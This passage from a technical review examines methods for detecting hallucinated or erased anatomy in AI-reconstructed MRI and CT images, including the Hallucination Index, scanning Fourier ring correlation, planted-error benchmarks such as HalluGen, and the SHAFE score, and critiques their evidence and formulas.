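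They used this to turn one image into a set of three in about 3 seconds, whereas a diffusion model can take several minutes per sample. A separate detector then looked for the ten most common abnormalities in the set. It missed fewer of them than it did in a single reconstruction or in ordinary sets of three, made either by two kinds of diffusion model or by three separately trained networks. In two published examples, the alternatives showed worn cartilage and a severe ligament sprain that the original reconstructions had smoothed over.

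A program designed to vary the signs of disease may invent some. Morshuis and colleagues therefore averaged the detector's confidence over the three images, so a finding that scored 0.9 in one image and zero in the other two counted as 0.3. Mean average precision, which penalises confident false alarms, stayed the same or improved. However, no radiologists took part, and for the version with hand-drawn boxes, the researchers placed the boxes near known abnormalities, which gave the program information that a doctor would not always have.

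Morshuis and colleagues designed the method because ordinary sampling mostly returns the most likely images. If a lesion has a 5% probability given the data, three correctly drawn samples will all omit it 86% of the time. A radiologist would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The new method does not measure probability, so a lesion that appears in two of three images does not have a 67% chance of being real.

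Low variance between samples is therefore weak evidence that an image is correct, as in the earlier case of a sampler trained only on healthy brains. Samples may agree because the measurements rule out every other image, or because the sampler never generates the others that fit. For example, a sampler for the three-pixel scanner could return (3, 7, 2) every time. The variance would be zero and every sample would fit the data, but a healthy patient would produce the same readings.

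More measurements can separate these cases, and Morshuis and colleagues suggest acquiring them while the patient is still in the scanner. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product, on accelerated scans. Image quality equalled or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artifacts. In two patients, artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional ones, confirmed that there were no lesions.

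## CT super-resolution: the Hallucination Index and scanning Fourier ring correlation

A null-space map shows only errors in content that the scanner did not record. But a program can also add false structure when the scanner has recorded everything, if the recording is noisy. A denoising network, for example, starts from a complete image and estimates the fine detail hidden by noise. The null space may then be empty, so the map would be blank even if the estimate is wrong.

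*Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that covers this case. Kc and colleagues, the FDA researchers who shrank and re-enlarged CT scans, object that a small false structure hardly affects such a score, because the score describes the whole image at once. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), compares small patches and draws a box around each one that looks wrong. Both methods need the true image.

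### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan and colleagues define hallucinations as something only a machine-learning program can produce, so a true image with ordinary noise added contains none, however noisy it is. They call this noisy image the zero-hallucination reference and match its noise to the noise left in the program's output.

Noise differs from one recording to the next, and a generative program can turn the same recording into different images. The index therefore compares two distributions, p for the program's outputs and q for the noisy truth, using a measure called the Hellinger distance:

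$$H=\sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{p(\hat x)\,q(\hat x)}\;d\hat x}$$

The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. H is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Tivnan and colleagues suggest loosely reading H as the percentage of the error that comes from hallucination rather than noise.

Estimating a full distribution over tens of thousands of pixels is impractical, so they treat both distributions as Gaussian, with means μ and covariances Σ. The distance then has an exact formula:

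$$H=\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\tfrac14(\mu_p-\mu_q)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q)^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q)+c\right)}$$

$$c=\tfrac14\log|\Sigma_p|+\tfrac14\log|\Sigma_q|-\tfrac12\log\left|\tfrac{\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q}{2}\right|$$

They also assume that the noise has the same character everywhere in the image. (The last term of c differs in their paper, probably through a misprint, since their version would not give zero for two identical distributions. This is the standard form.)

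A single pixel shows how the index behaves. Suppose the program makes it 10 units too bright on average, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ in the output and the reference. The index is then

$$H=\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{10^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)}$$

This gives 0.34 if σ is 10, 0.63 if σ is 5 and 0.98 if σ is 2. The error is the same each time, but the index rises as the noise shrinks. With no noise, any error gives an index of 1. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that a program meant to produce noiseless images will always score 100%. They defend this score by saying that none of the remaining variation is noise, but a nearly perfect image then scores the same as one full of false cells.

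For a whole image with equal, independent noise in every pixel, the 10² in the formula becomes the sum of squared errors over all pixels. An invented cell and a slight blur with the same total squared error would then have the same index, and also the same PSNR. The covariance terms can add information when the output varies in broader patches than ordinary noise does, but they do not show where in the image the variation occurs.

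### Denoising brain tissue

Tivnan and colleagues tested the index on electron microscope images of neurons. Mapping a cubic millimetre of brain produces hundreds of terabytes of data, and scanning faster saves time but adds noise. They simulated 64 noisy recordings of each of 1,000 test images at each of five noise levels, then removed the noise with a diffusion model they had trained on 10,000 other images. The model can stop at any step, so the natural reference for each step is the true image with the amount of noise that should remain at that point.

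Starting from cleaner recordings lowered both the squared error and the index. Running more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index. Tivnan and colleagues conclude that a program hallucinates more when it denoises more aggressively. Their error images support this, since the errors look more like cell structures at later steps. But some of the rise comes from the formula, which gives the same error a higher index as the noise shrinks.

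A reviewer of Tivnan and colleagues' paper asked for a test with hallucinations deliberately added in different numbers, sizes and shapes. The published paper has no such test, so it does not show how the index responds to a single false structure of known size. The same reviewer pointed out that the index rates a distribution of outputs rather than an individual image. This weakens the suggestion that the index could serve as a warning label for radiologists, because a hospital has neither the true image nor 64 repeated recordings of each patient.

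### PET scans and the case for patches

In their 2025 DREAM report, Xia and colleagues adapt the index for nuclear medicine, using the denoising of whole-body PET scans as their example. Most denoising programs don't have intermediate steps with a known amount of noise, so they estimate the noise from the liver, where uptake of the tracer is fairly even. They divide the average brightness by the standard deviation within a spherical region of the liver about 3 cm across. They then add noise to one of the two images until their ratios match.

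Suppose the average is 100 in both images, and the standard deviation is 5 in the reference and 10 in the output. The ratios are 20 and 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8.7 to the reference brings its ratio down to 10 as well. (Xia and colleagues write that the noise goes into the image with the lower ratio, which would widen the gap. They evidently mean the higher.)

The paper illustrates the method with two denoising programs. The output of Med-DDPM, a diffusion model, looked better and had clearer anatomy than LeqMod-Unet's, but it also had more false content and a higher index. This is encouraging, but one example cannot show how reliably the index ranks programs.

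A single measurement in the liver does not represent the noise in the rest of the body, so Xia and colleagues recommend calculating the index separately for smaller regions, or patches. A small lesion also affects the index more in a patch, because it makes up a larger share of the points. They expect the index to respond to false lesions because these add a few unusually bright points to the brightness distribution. Suppose a program adds 100 points brighter than anything in the reference. In a scan of a million points, the Hellinger distance between the two brightness distributions is 0.007. In a patch of 1,000 points, it is 0.23. Even in a patch, comparing brightness alone would not reveal that a lesion had moved from one side to the other.

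Xia and colleagues list several other limitations. Nobody knows what value of the index would be clinically unacceptable, so it is useful only for comparing programs. The method adds Gaussian noise, but noise in PET does not follow a Gaussian pattern. The index also gives a false hot spot in the liver the same weight as one in the bowel, where it would usually matter less. They suggest using a map of the organs to correct this.

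The index also fits poorly with the researchers' own narrow definition of hallucination, which excludes erased lesions. Swapping the two distributions does not change the Hellinger distance, so erasing a lesion can raise it as much as inventing one. The researchers accept that existing measures do not adequately separate hallucinations from other errors.

### How scanning Fourier ring correlation works

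Kc and colleagues built sFRC on the observations that hallucinations a reader would overlook are usually small and tend to appear at intermediate levels of detail. Coarse shapes nearly always match the reference, even around a false structure. The finest detail is mostly noise and edges, so it nearly always differs from the reference, even where the anatomy is right.

The program therefore divides the output and the reference into matching square patches and compares each pair by fineness. In the main CT test, each patch is 64 pixels wide, or about 3 cm, and a slice has 64 of them. A Fourier transform turns each patch into a set of spatial frequencies, like those in k-space. The program groups frequencies of similar fineness into rings and calculates the agreement within each ring:

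$$\mathrm{FRC}(i)=\frac{\sum_{q\in i}\hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^{*}(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q\in i}|\hat f_1(q)|^2\;\sum_{q\in i}|\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

Here the two f̂ terms are the transforms of the output patch and the reference patch, q runs over the frequencies in ring i, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The result is 1 if the patches contain the same pattern at that level of detail and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Electron microscopists have long used this formula to measure resolution by comparing two images of the same object.

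Agreement typically starts near 1 for coarse shapes and falls as the detail gets finer. For CT, Kc and colleagues treat agreement as lost once the curve drops to 0.5. Call the frequency at that point x_c. The program flags a patch if agreement ends too early, that is, if

$$x_c\le x_h$$

where x_h is the hallucination threshold. Raising x_h demands agreement on finer detail, so the program flags more patches.

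They set x_h to 0.33 cycles per millimetre, or one repeat every 3.0 mm. The shrunken CT image has 1.92 mm pixels, so it can only record patterns that repeat every 3.8 mm or more. A patch therefore passes only if it agrees with the reference on detail slightly finer than the network's input could record.

Kc and colleagues chose that setting using five enlarged CT slices. After consulting a medical officer, they marked three kinds of error in the slices: plaque-like spots, indentations and unnatural changes of shape. They then raised the threshold in steps of 0.01. At 0.25 the program missed almost all the marked errors, and at 0.35 it caught almost all of them. They relaxed the threshold to 0.33, which still caught errors of all three kinds. Patches 96 pixels wide or larger diluted small errors with correct anatomy, while patches of 32 pixels or smaller tended to cause false alarms.

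The formula also misses changes in contrast, a limitation the paper does not discuss. It divides by the strength of both patches in each ring, so it compares only their patterns. If a network reduced a lesion in an otherwise uniform patch to a third of its true contrast, the correlation would stay at 1 apart from the effect of noise, and the image could pass.

### False folds, plaques and air in CT scans

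Kc and colleagues tested two networks that enlarge CT slices fourfold. SRGAN is a conventional GAN, and SR-WGAN uses a more advanced generator and a different form of adversarial training. Both had trained on scans from six patients, reconstructed with a smooth kernel, a filter setting that suppresses noise and fine detail. The test scans covered one other patient from the upper abdomen to the lower leg, in 188 slices. Kc and colleagues used a smooth version of these scans and a sharp one, which was unfamiliar to the networks. (One passage of the paper describes SR-WGAN's training scans as sharp, but the results table and the supplement both give smooth.)

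Besides splitting a bowel loop in two, SRGAN created false folds in the bowel. In one abdominal slice, sFRC missed several patches with these folds, but it flagged the same region three and five slices further along. Kc and colleagues conclude that the method works better on a stack of slices than on a single one. A stack helps when a fault runs through several slices, but sFRC can detect a false spot confined to one slice only in that slice.

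SRGAN also added a plaque-like spot along the border of a structure and made fat nearby so dark it looked like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, because air there can indicate a perforated bowel. None of the errors Kc and colleagues had marked for tuning involved false air, so the method can detect at least some kinds of error it was not tuned to find.

SR-WGAN produced the same false air, the same kind of spot, and a more exaggerated false cut in the tissue. In that image, sFRC also flagged a patch that Kc and colleagues consider a false alarm.

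### Better scores and more flagged patches

The table compares the two networks with bicubic interpolation, which enlarges an image by fitting smooth curves between its pixels, without learning from other scans. Lower values are better for both the Hellinger distance and the share of flagged patches.

| Test scans | Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Hellinger distance | Share of patches flagged by sFRC |
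|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Bicubic | 33.85 | 0.904 | 0.216 | 0.368 |
| Smooth | SRGAN | 36.74 | 0.945 | 0.328 | 0.037 |
| Smooth | SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 0.970 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
| Sharp | Bicubic | 32.86 | 0.818 | 0.277 | 0.390 |
| Sharp | SRGAN | 33.72 | 0.860 | 0.302 | 0.065 |
| Sharp | SR-WGAN | 36.05 | 0.878 | 0.242 | 0.075 |

On the sharp scans, SR-WGAN had a higher SSIM than SRGAN and a PSNR 2.33 decibels higher, which means its squared error was roughly 40% lower. Yet sFRC flagged 901 of its 12,032 patches, compared with 787 for SRGAN. On the smooth scans, it flagged 502 patches for SR-WGAN and 451 for SRGAN. If the flags are right, the network with the better scores had more false or missing structures.

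Kc and colleagues concede that the increase in flagged patches could come from false alarms instead of extra hallucinations. They had tuned the threshold on SRGAN's errors and reused it for SR-WGAN without marking any of SR-WGAN's errors. If SR-WGAN's flags on the sharp scans included 114 more false alarms than SRGAN's, the two networks would have the same number of faulty patches. SR-WGAN's errors also tended to spread over several patches, so one false structure could count more than once.

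Kc and colleagues did not run a blinded check, which could settle this. In such a check, experts would look at random flagged and unflagged patches from both networks without knowing which network had made them.

The difference between the networks is also small, with about four flagged patches per slice for SRGAN and five for SR-WGAN. All 188 slices come from one patient, and neighbouring slices look alike, so they are far from independent tests. The five slices used for tuning came from the same patient. Kc and colleagues therefore show that sFRC can find new errors in that patient, but not that the CT threshold works for other people. Tuning on the test patient may also have affected the comparison between the networks, since the marked errors were all SRGAN's.

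The comparison between sharp and smooth scans is more convincing. For both networks, sFRC flagged about 75% more patches on the unfamiliar sharp scans than on the smooth ones. In one published example, a false indentation on the sharp version almost disappeared on the smooth one. PSNR and SSIM were also worse on the sharp scans, so they also indicated a problem.

### Why plain interpolation does worst

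sFRC flagged far more patches for bicubic interpolation than for either network, about 25 per slice on the sharp scans. Interpolation blurs, but it has no training set from which to take a false plaque or an extra loop of bowel. It can't recover detail finer than the small image holds, and the threshold lies just beyond that limit, so it tends to fail wherever the original contains such detail.

Lost detail therefore counts toward the "hallucination rate." This fits Kc and colleagues' definition, which includes the removal of true structures, but it makes the name misleading. Many of the bicubic patches would probably not count as hallucinations under Jin and colleagues' definition, which excludes blur and missing texture. The rate also doesn't distinguish added structures from lost ones, so someone has to inspect the flagged patches to find out which caused SR-WGAN's extra flags.

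Kc and colleagues found the same problem when they applied sFRC to conventional CT faults. They simulated blur, noise, geometric distortion and missing viewing angles, and sFRC flagged most of the patches in each image with the CT settings unchanged. They do not regard these visible faults as hallucinations, and recommend measuring them with PSNR, SSIM or a whole-image correlation instead. A user therefore has to rule out ordinary blur and noise before treating a high rate of flagged patches as evidence of invented anatomy.

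The Hellinger distances in the table lead to different conclusions again. On the smooth scans, bicubic interpolation has the best value and SRGAN the worst. Kc and colleagues present this column as a test of the Hallucination Index, but they do not describe adding matched noise to the reference, a central step in Tivnan and colleagues' method. The numbers are therefore better evidence against a plain Hellinger distance over whole images than against the index.

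### Brain MRI: similar rankings, different scales

For MRI, Kc and colleagues used five of the children's brain images on which Bhadra and colleagues had tested their hallucination maps, and the same U-Net, which had been trained on adults. They tried different settings on one image until the flagged patches overlapped as well as possible with its hallucination map, without using errors marked by a doctor. The best settings were patches 48 pixels wide and a required agreement of 0.75. The researchers then tested sFRC on the other four images, which contained 196 patches.

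| Method | Acceleration | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | None | 30.54 | 0.96 | 0.264 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Twofold | 29.23 | 0.95 | 0.240 | 22 | 0.112 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Threefold | 27.67 | 0.92 | 0.233 | 60 | 0.306 |
| U-Net | Threefold | 28.18 | 0.93 | 0.230 | 43 | 0.219 |
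| Total variation | Threefold | 28.13 | 0.93 | 0.223 | 42 | 0.214 |

Kc and colleagues label PSNR and SSIM as inconsistent with the hallucinations found and sFRC as consistent. For these rows, that is too harsh, because PSNR and sFRC rank the methods in nearly the same order. The two rankings differ only in the order of the U-Net and total variation, which are 0.05 decibels apart in PSNR and one patch apart in sFRC.

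Kc and colleagues have a better argument about scale. The U-Net's SSIM is only about 0.03 below the full scan's, which could suggest that the two images are almost equally good, but the number of flagged patches rises from 2 to 43. The PSNR gap is less reassuring than they imply, because 2.36 decibels corresponds to a squared error about 1.7 times as large. In this test, sFRC shows more clearly how much of the image is affected and draws boxes that show where to look.

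The Hellinger distance nearly reverses the order and gives the full scan the worst value. A likely reason is that the full scan includes all the noise added to the k-space data, while the U-Net and total variation smooth some of it away.

Kc and colleagues also note that neither the U-Net nor total variation reduced the number of flagged patches at threefold acceleration to the level at twofold. They take this as a sign that sFRC is consistent with the rule that processing cannot restore information the scanner never recorded. This is a reasonable check, but PSNR also passes it.

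### What sFRC missed

Kc and colleagues reviewed the flagged patches in the four MRI images with a medical officer. Nearly all contained some fault, such as thickened grey matter, a lost groove in the brain's surface, dark bands or a missing dark spot. Some of these faults might be tolerable in exchange for a faster scan. The review is some evidence that sFRC raises few false alarms, though the reviewers knew that it had flagged every patch they were judging. Kc and colleagues didn't report how many faults the unflagged patches contained, so the share of errors that sFRC misses is unknown.

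sFRC missed some errors, including the loss of the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres, where they enter one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities in the total variation image. In the U-Net image, sFRC flagged a deformed groove that the hallucination map missed, and neither method flagged another area with constricted white matter and thickened grey matter.

A CT test shows how much sFRC's results depend on its settings. Kc and colleagues applied sFRC to an image reconstructed from only 36 viewing angles by PAIL, a recent method that combines neural networks with the physics of the scanner. With the settings from the super-resolution test, sFRC flagged nothing. They then reduced the patches to 48 pixels and raised the threshold to 0.50 cycles per millimetre, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 2 mm. With these settings, sFRC flagged several regions of the same image, and a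 medical officer confirmed faults in how the bowel appeared, false dark bands and a missing boundary between muscles. When sFRC flags nothing, it therefore means only that the patches passed at the chosen settings.

Plotting the share of flagged patches over a range of thresholds avoids relying on a single one. The plot resembles the curve doctors use to compare a test's sensitivity with its false alarms, but it does not separate correct flags from false alarms. For SRGAN, the curve starts near zero at a threshold of 0.25 and climbs as the threshold rises, and it is higher for sharp scans than for smooth ones. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that validating the curve will take considerable work, and propose checking whether a lesion detector performs worse on images from methods with higher curves.

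They also tried SSIM, FID and pixel error on small patches, including patches filtered to keep only coarse, medium or fine detail. None systematically separated the hallucinated patches from the others. The paper gives no figures for these trials, which would otherwise be a strong argument for ring correlation over a simpler patch-based score.

### Use by developers

The FDA added sFRC to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in September 2025. The entry recommends that companies developing CT and MRI software use it in tests before applying for clearance. Kc and colleagues report that authorisations of AI software for reconstructing and processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018, which means many companies could use such a test.

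The entry overstates one result by describing the flagged MRI patches as overlapping "fully" with the regions from the theory-based maps, whereas the paper shows several disagreements. It is more careful about the method's limits, stating that the FDA has not validated sFRC for converting one type of scan into another. The right threshold can also differ between body parts and types of scan, so a developer who moves from abdominal CT to brain MRI needs a new set of known errors to retune it.

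## Low-field MRI with planted false structures: a test of the scores

A set of known errors is hard to obtain because experts disagree about which details are false. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30. Kc and colleagues tuned sFRC on errors they had marked themselves with a medical officer's advice, so a different team might have tuned it differently. In December 2025, Kim and colleagues introduced HalluGen, a program that avoids this disagreement by planting false structures in known places.

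### Small shapes inserted into knee scans

Cheng, Calivá and colleagues had earlier planted simpler structures. In *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020), they added tiny shapes to knee scans and searched for the ones that a network failed to reconstruct. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, a longer paper by the same group (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues), gives more detail.

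The researchers tested two networks, one of which, I-RIM, had won the single-coil track of the 2019 fastMRI challenge. For each fastMRI slice, they generated 11 random shapes of 10 connected pixels, placed them near the centre of the image and undersampled the result. They kept the shape that the network reconstructed worst, and counted it as lost if the normalised squared error in and just around it exceeded 0.25. They then retrained the networks with extra weight on such shapes.

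| Network | Slices with a lost shape, fourfold | Slices with a lost shape, eightfold | PSNR, fourfold (dB) | SSIM, fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 89% | 93% | 31.85 | 0.721 |
| U-Net, retrained | 3% | 13% | 31.78 | 0.719 |
| I-RIM | 11% | 91% | 32.45 | 0.750 |
| I-RIM, retrained | 0.01% | 3% | 32.48 | 0.750 |

After retraining, the U-Net almost stopped losing the shapes, but its PSNR and SSIM both fell slightly. A developer who used either score to choose between the original and retrained U-Nets would pick the original, which loses small features. Missing data cannot be the main reason the U-Net lost shapes, because more than 99% of them still left a measurable trace after undersampling.

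The benefit of retraining did not carry over well to real lesions. A radiologist had drawn boxes around lesions in the same collection, and retraining the U-Net hardly changed the error inside those boxes (0.0521 before and 0.0528 after, at fourfold acceleration). Retraining I-RIM on the real lesions reduced that error from 0.0465 to 0.0423 but did not make the network better at preserving the inserted shapes. Calivá and colleagues conclude that the shapes may not represent real abnormalities. The method also tests only whether a network erases structure, not whether it invents structure.

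### How HalluGen plants an error

HalluGen's false structures look like anatomy. The test case is low-field MRI, which uses weaker and cheaper magnets. Hospitals with few resources rely on it, but its images are coarse, so developers train software to sharpen them. Kim and colleagues imitated low-field scans by altering the contrast of high-quality brain images, shrinking them fourfold and blurring them. They took this method from their earlier paper, *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025).

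They restored the images with Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a diffusion method that nudges the image towards the data at every step:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t)-\lambda\,\nabla\|y-A(\hat x_0)\|^2+\text{noise}$$

Here μ is the network's slightly cleaner version of the current image, and x̂₀ is its estimate of the finished image. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the mismatch with the data y grows fastest, so subtracting that term reduces the mismatch.

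To plant an intrinsic error, which contradicts the data, HalluGen reverses the sign of this nudge inside a chosen patch. To plant an extrinsic error, which agrees with the data, it keeps the nudge everywhere and adds two pushes away from the true image x inside the patch:

$$+\;\gamma_1\nabla\|m\odot(\hat x_0-x)\|^2+\gamma_2\nabla\|m\odot(F(\hat x_0)-F(x))\|^2$$

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The first push changes the pixels, and the second changes the features F, which by default come from MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images. In a test on 250 images, adding the second push doubled the error in the patches. HalluGen applies neither push during the last ten steps, so that the diffusion model can turn the patch into plausible tissue.

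Each false image has one to three planted patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide, which cover between 0.4% and 2.6% of a 256 by 256 pixel slice. HalluGen chooses patches where the brightness varies, because the diffusion model tends to undo errors in smooth tissue. It also repeats any attempt that differs too little from the true image. As published, this check requires only that the patch's average brightness differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. It would therefore reject a change of shape that left the average the same, but could accept a faint brightening.

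The dataset has 4,350 images, three made from each of 1,450 brain slices. One is an ordinary DPS output that serves as the clean baseline, one has intrinsic errors, and one has extrinsic errors. The intrinsic errors mostly distort the shape or size of real structures, while the extrinsic errors tend to add new ones.

None of the brains has any disease. The preprint describes the true images as scans of healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public research collection. But in the supplement to the 2026 published version, Kim and colleagues write that the true images in the released dataset were generated by the diffusion model. If they also ran the benchmark on these generated images, it may have been easier than real restoration, because the diffusion model only had to recover images of a kind it can produce.

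### Do the false images look real?

Kim and colleagues tested realism in three ways. FID was 0.32 for the clean baseline and 0.36 to 0.43 for HalluGen's images, depending on the feature extractor used for planting. A program outlined grey matter, white matter and fluid inside the patches. The overlap with the true tissue, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 for the baseline and 0.36 for the false images. Two experts tried to pick out the false images in a mix with baseline ones and were right 50.5% of the time.

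The fall in overlap is good evidence that the patches show the wrong anatomy. FID is much weaker evidence that they look real. When the researchers simply rotated the patches as a comparison, FID stayed at 0.32 despite the visible seams, so it cannot establish that other patches have no seams.

The experts' result is more convincing, but they compared the false images with DPS outputs, not real scans, so it shows only that the planted errors look no more artificial than the rest of a DPS reconstruction.

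### How the ordinary scores did

Kim and colleagues then calculated each score against the true image and measured how well it separated false images from clean ones using the AUC, which here is the chance that a false image scores worse than a clean one. MS-SSIM, a variant of SSIM, repeats the comparison on successively smaller copies of the two images, so it responds to both fine and coarse structure.

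| Score | AUC, intrinsic errors | AUC, extrinsic errors | Blurred clean image scores better, intrinsic | Blurred clean image scores better, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 76% | 49% |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 22% | 8% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 84% | 27% |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 14% | 12% |

PSNR and LPIPS were no better than chance at detecting extrinsic errors. SSIM and MS-SSIM were worse than chance, with AUCs below 0.5, which means that they usually gave the false images better scores. With an AUC of 0.21, MS-SSIM would rate the false image higher in 79% of random pairs. Reversing the score would raise this AUC to 0.79 but lower the AUC for intrinsic errors from 0.79 to 0.21, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of error an image contains.

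The last two columns come from a test that blurred the clean images by increasing amounts and averaged the results. LPIPS gave the blurred clean image a better score than the sharp false one only 12% to 14% of the time. This matters when choosing between a program that blurs uncertain detail and one that invents it. But blur also removes real detail, so a low percentage is a fault in a score only where the blur is mild enough to leave the anatomy readable.

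The figure of 0.21 may be wrong. Kim and colleagues also report an effect size d, the difference between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two measures are linked by

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. For extrinsic errors, every other score in the benchmark fits this formula to within 0.02. MS-SSIM's effect size is only 0.16, which implies an AUC of 0.46 if the false images score better. Its intrinsic value is also higher than the formula predicts, 0.79 instead of 0.69. Very lopsided distributions could explain the gap, and so could a mistake in the table.

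### Why a false image might deserve a better score

A second doubt is whether the clean images were really clean. Inside the patches, the average squared mismatch with the data was 0.006 for the baseline and 0.003 for the extrinsic errors, so the false images fitted the measurements better than the supposedly clean ones.

The way HalluGen works suggests a reason. By default it takes the finished baseline, adds some noise back and reruns the last 200 steps, still pulling the image towards the data. This gives the false images a second round of restoration that the baseline doesn't get. Outside the patches, HalluGen blends the new result with the baseline, so some of the improvement could spread to the other 97% or more of the image. Even a slight improvement there could outweigh a planted error in a whole-image average such as SSIM.

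If so, images with false anatomy score better partly because the scores correctly reflect better restoration elsewhere. Kim and colleagues could check this by running the second round without planting anything and using the result as the clean image, but they report neither this comparison nor the error outside the patches. This doubt applies mainly to AUC values below 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 would still mean that the score gave no useful warning, since a user cares about the whole image the program delivers.

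The benchmark also sets a harder task than developers usually face. Developers normally compare two programs on the same brain, but the benchmark applies one threshold to all brains, so a false image of one brain has to score worse than a clean image of another. Planting an extrinsic error raised the squared error inside the patches from 0.022 to 0.041. Two patches 20 pixels wide cover 1.2% of the slice, so if the rest of the image stayed the same and had an error similar to the baseline's, PSNR would fall by about 0.05 decibels. A comparison on the same brain would show that drop, but differences between brains easily hide it.

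### SHAFE: giving the worst patch the most weight

Kim and colleagues designed their own score, Semantic Hallucination Assessment via Feature Evaluation (SHAFE), to keep a small error from disappearing in an average. It first removes the finest detail from the output and the true image. A pretrained network then extracts features from both, and SHAFE calculates a distance δ between them for each patch. The final score is a weighted average:

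$$\mathrm{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

This weighting, called softmax, gives patches with larger distances exponentially more weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight depends on distance. It is 0.01 for two of the three feature extractors tested and 0.005 for the third.

Suppose an image has 100 patches. The distance is 0.10 in one patch, which contains a false fold, and 0.02 in each of the other 99. The plain average is 0.0208, barely above the 0.0200 for an image without the fold. With τ at 0.01, the false patch has a raw weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each of the others has e², or about 7.4. The false patch therefore gets 97% of the total weight, and SHAFE is 0.097, nearly five times its value without the fold. If τ were 0.1, the false patch would get only 2% of the weight and SHAFE would be 0.022.

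But the same arithmetic makes SHAFE depend on the worst error and barely on the number of errors. A second false fold just like the first would raise the score only from 0.097 to 0.099. A single harmless difference can also dominate it. Kim and colleagues found that SHAFE sometimes responds strongly to brightness differences at the edge of the brain, where the anatomy is right. It can also miss fine artifacts such as repeating grids, because its first step filters them out.

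The next table compares SHAFE with the ordinary scores. The last column is for real outputs of restoration programs.

| Score | AUC, intrinsic errors | AUC, extrinsic errors | AUC, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
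| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On intrinsic errors, MS-SSIM nearly ties with SHAFE and beats the version that uses DINOv3, a network trained on general images without labels. SHAFE is clearly better only on extrinsic errors. At their best thresholds, the MedSAM version missed 32% of the false images and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones, while SSIM missed 99% of the false images.

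The weighting explains only part of the improvement. In a test on 300 images, SHAFE without the filter or the weighting had an AUC of 0.52. The filter alone raised this to 0.55, the weighting alone to 0.64, and the two together to 0.78. A deeper layer of the feature extractor alone gave 0.63, compared with 0.78 for two shallow layers.

Kim and colleagues built both the test and SHAFE, and the test is likely to favour SHAFE for two reasons. They compared SHAFE's settings on images from the dataset that also supplies the benchmark. HalluGen also plants extrinsic errors by pushing MedSAM's features away from the truth, and SHAFE with MedSAM measures that same difference. This second advantage appears to be small, since SHAFE did almost as well with the other two extractors.

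### Real restoration errors

The real outputs are a better test because nobody planted the errors. Kim and colleagues labelled 300 images from the restoration programs SwinIR, EDSR and ESRGAN as containing a hallucination or not. SHAFE with DINOv3 reached 0.79, well above every ordinary score. SHAFE with ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, only tied with PSNR at 0.58, although it had been the best of the three at detecting intrinsic planted errors.

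The ranking on planted errors therefore did not predict the ranking on real ones. The softmax weighting was also not enough by itself, since all three versions share it. Measuring how much it contributes on real outputs would require averaging DINOv3's distances without the weighting, and Kim and colleagues do not report that result.

People had to decide what was false to make these labels, which is the problem HalluGen was meant to solve. Deciding whether an image contains any hallucination is probably easier than marking where it is, but Kim and colleagues give no measure of agreement for the labels. They also don't say how many of the hallucinated images came from each program. If most came from ESRGAN, a GAN, a score could do well partly by responding to that program's style.

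### Warnings without a true image

SHAFE, like sFRC, needs the true image. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a detector that uses only the low-field scan and the restored image to estimate whether the restoration contains a hallucination. On 702 HalluGen images, its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones. On the 300 real outputs, its AUC was 0.73, slightly better than that of SHAFE with MedSAM, even though SHAFE used the true image.

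The paper describes the detector as trained on the full dataset of 4,350 images but tested on a held-out part of it. These descriptions cannot both be literally true, and any overlap between the training and test images would inflate the first two results. The result on real outputs does not have this problem.

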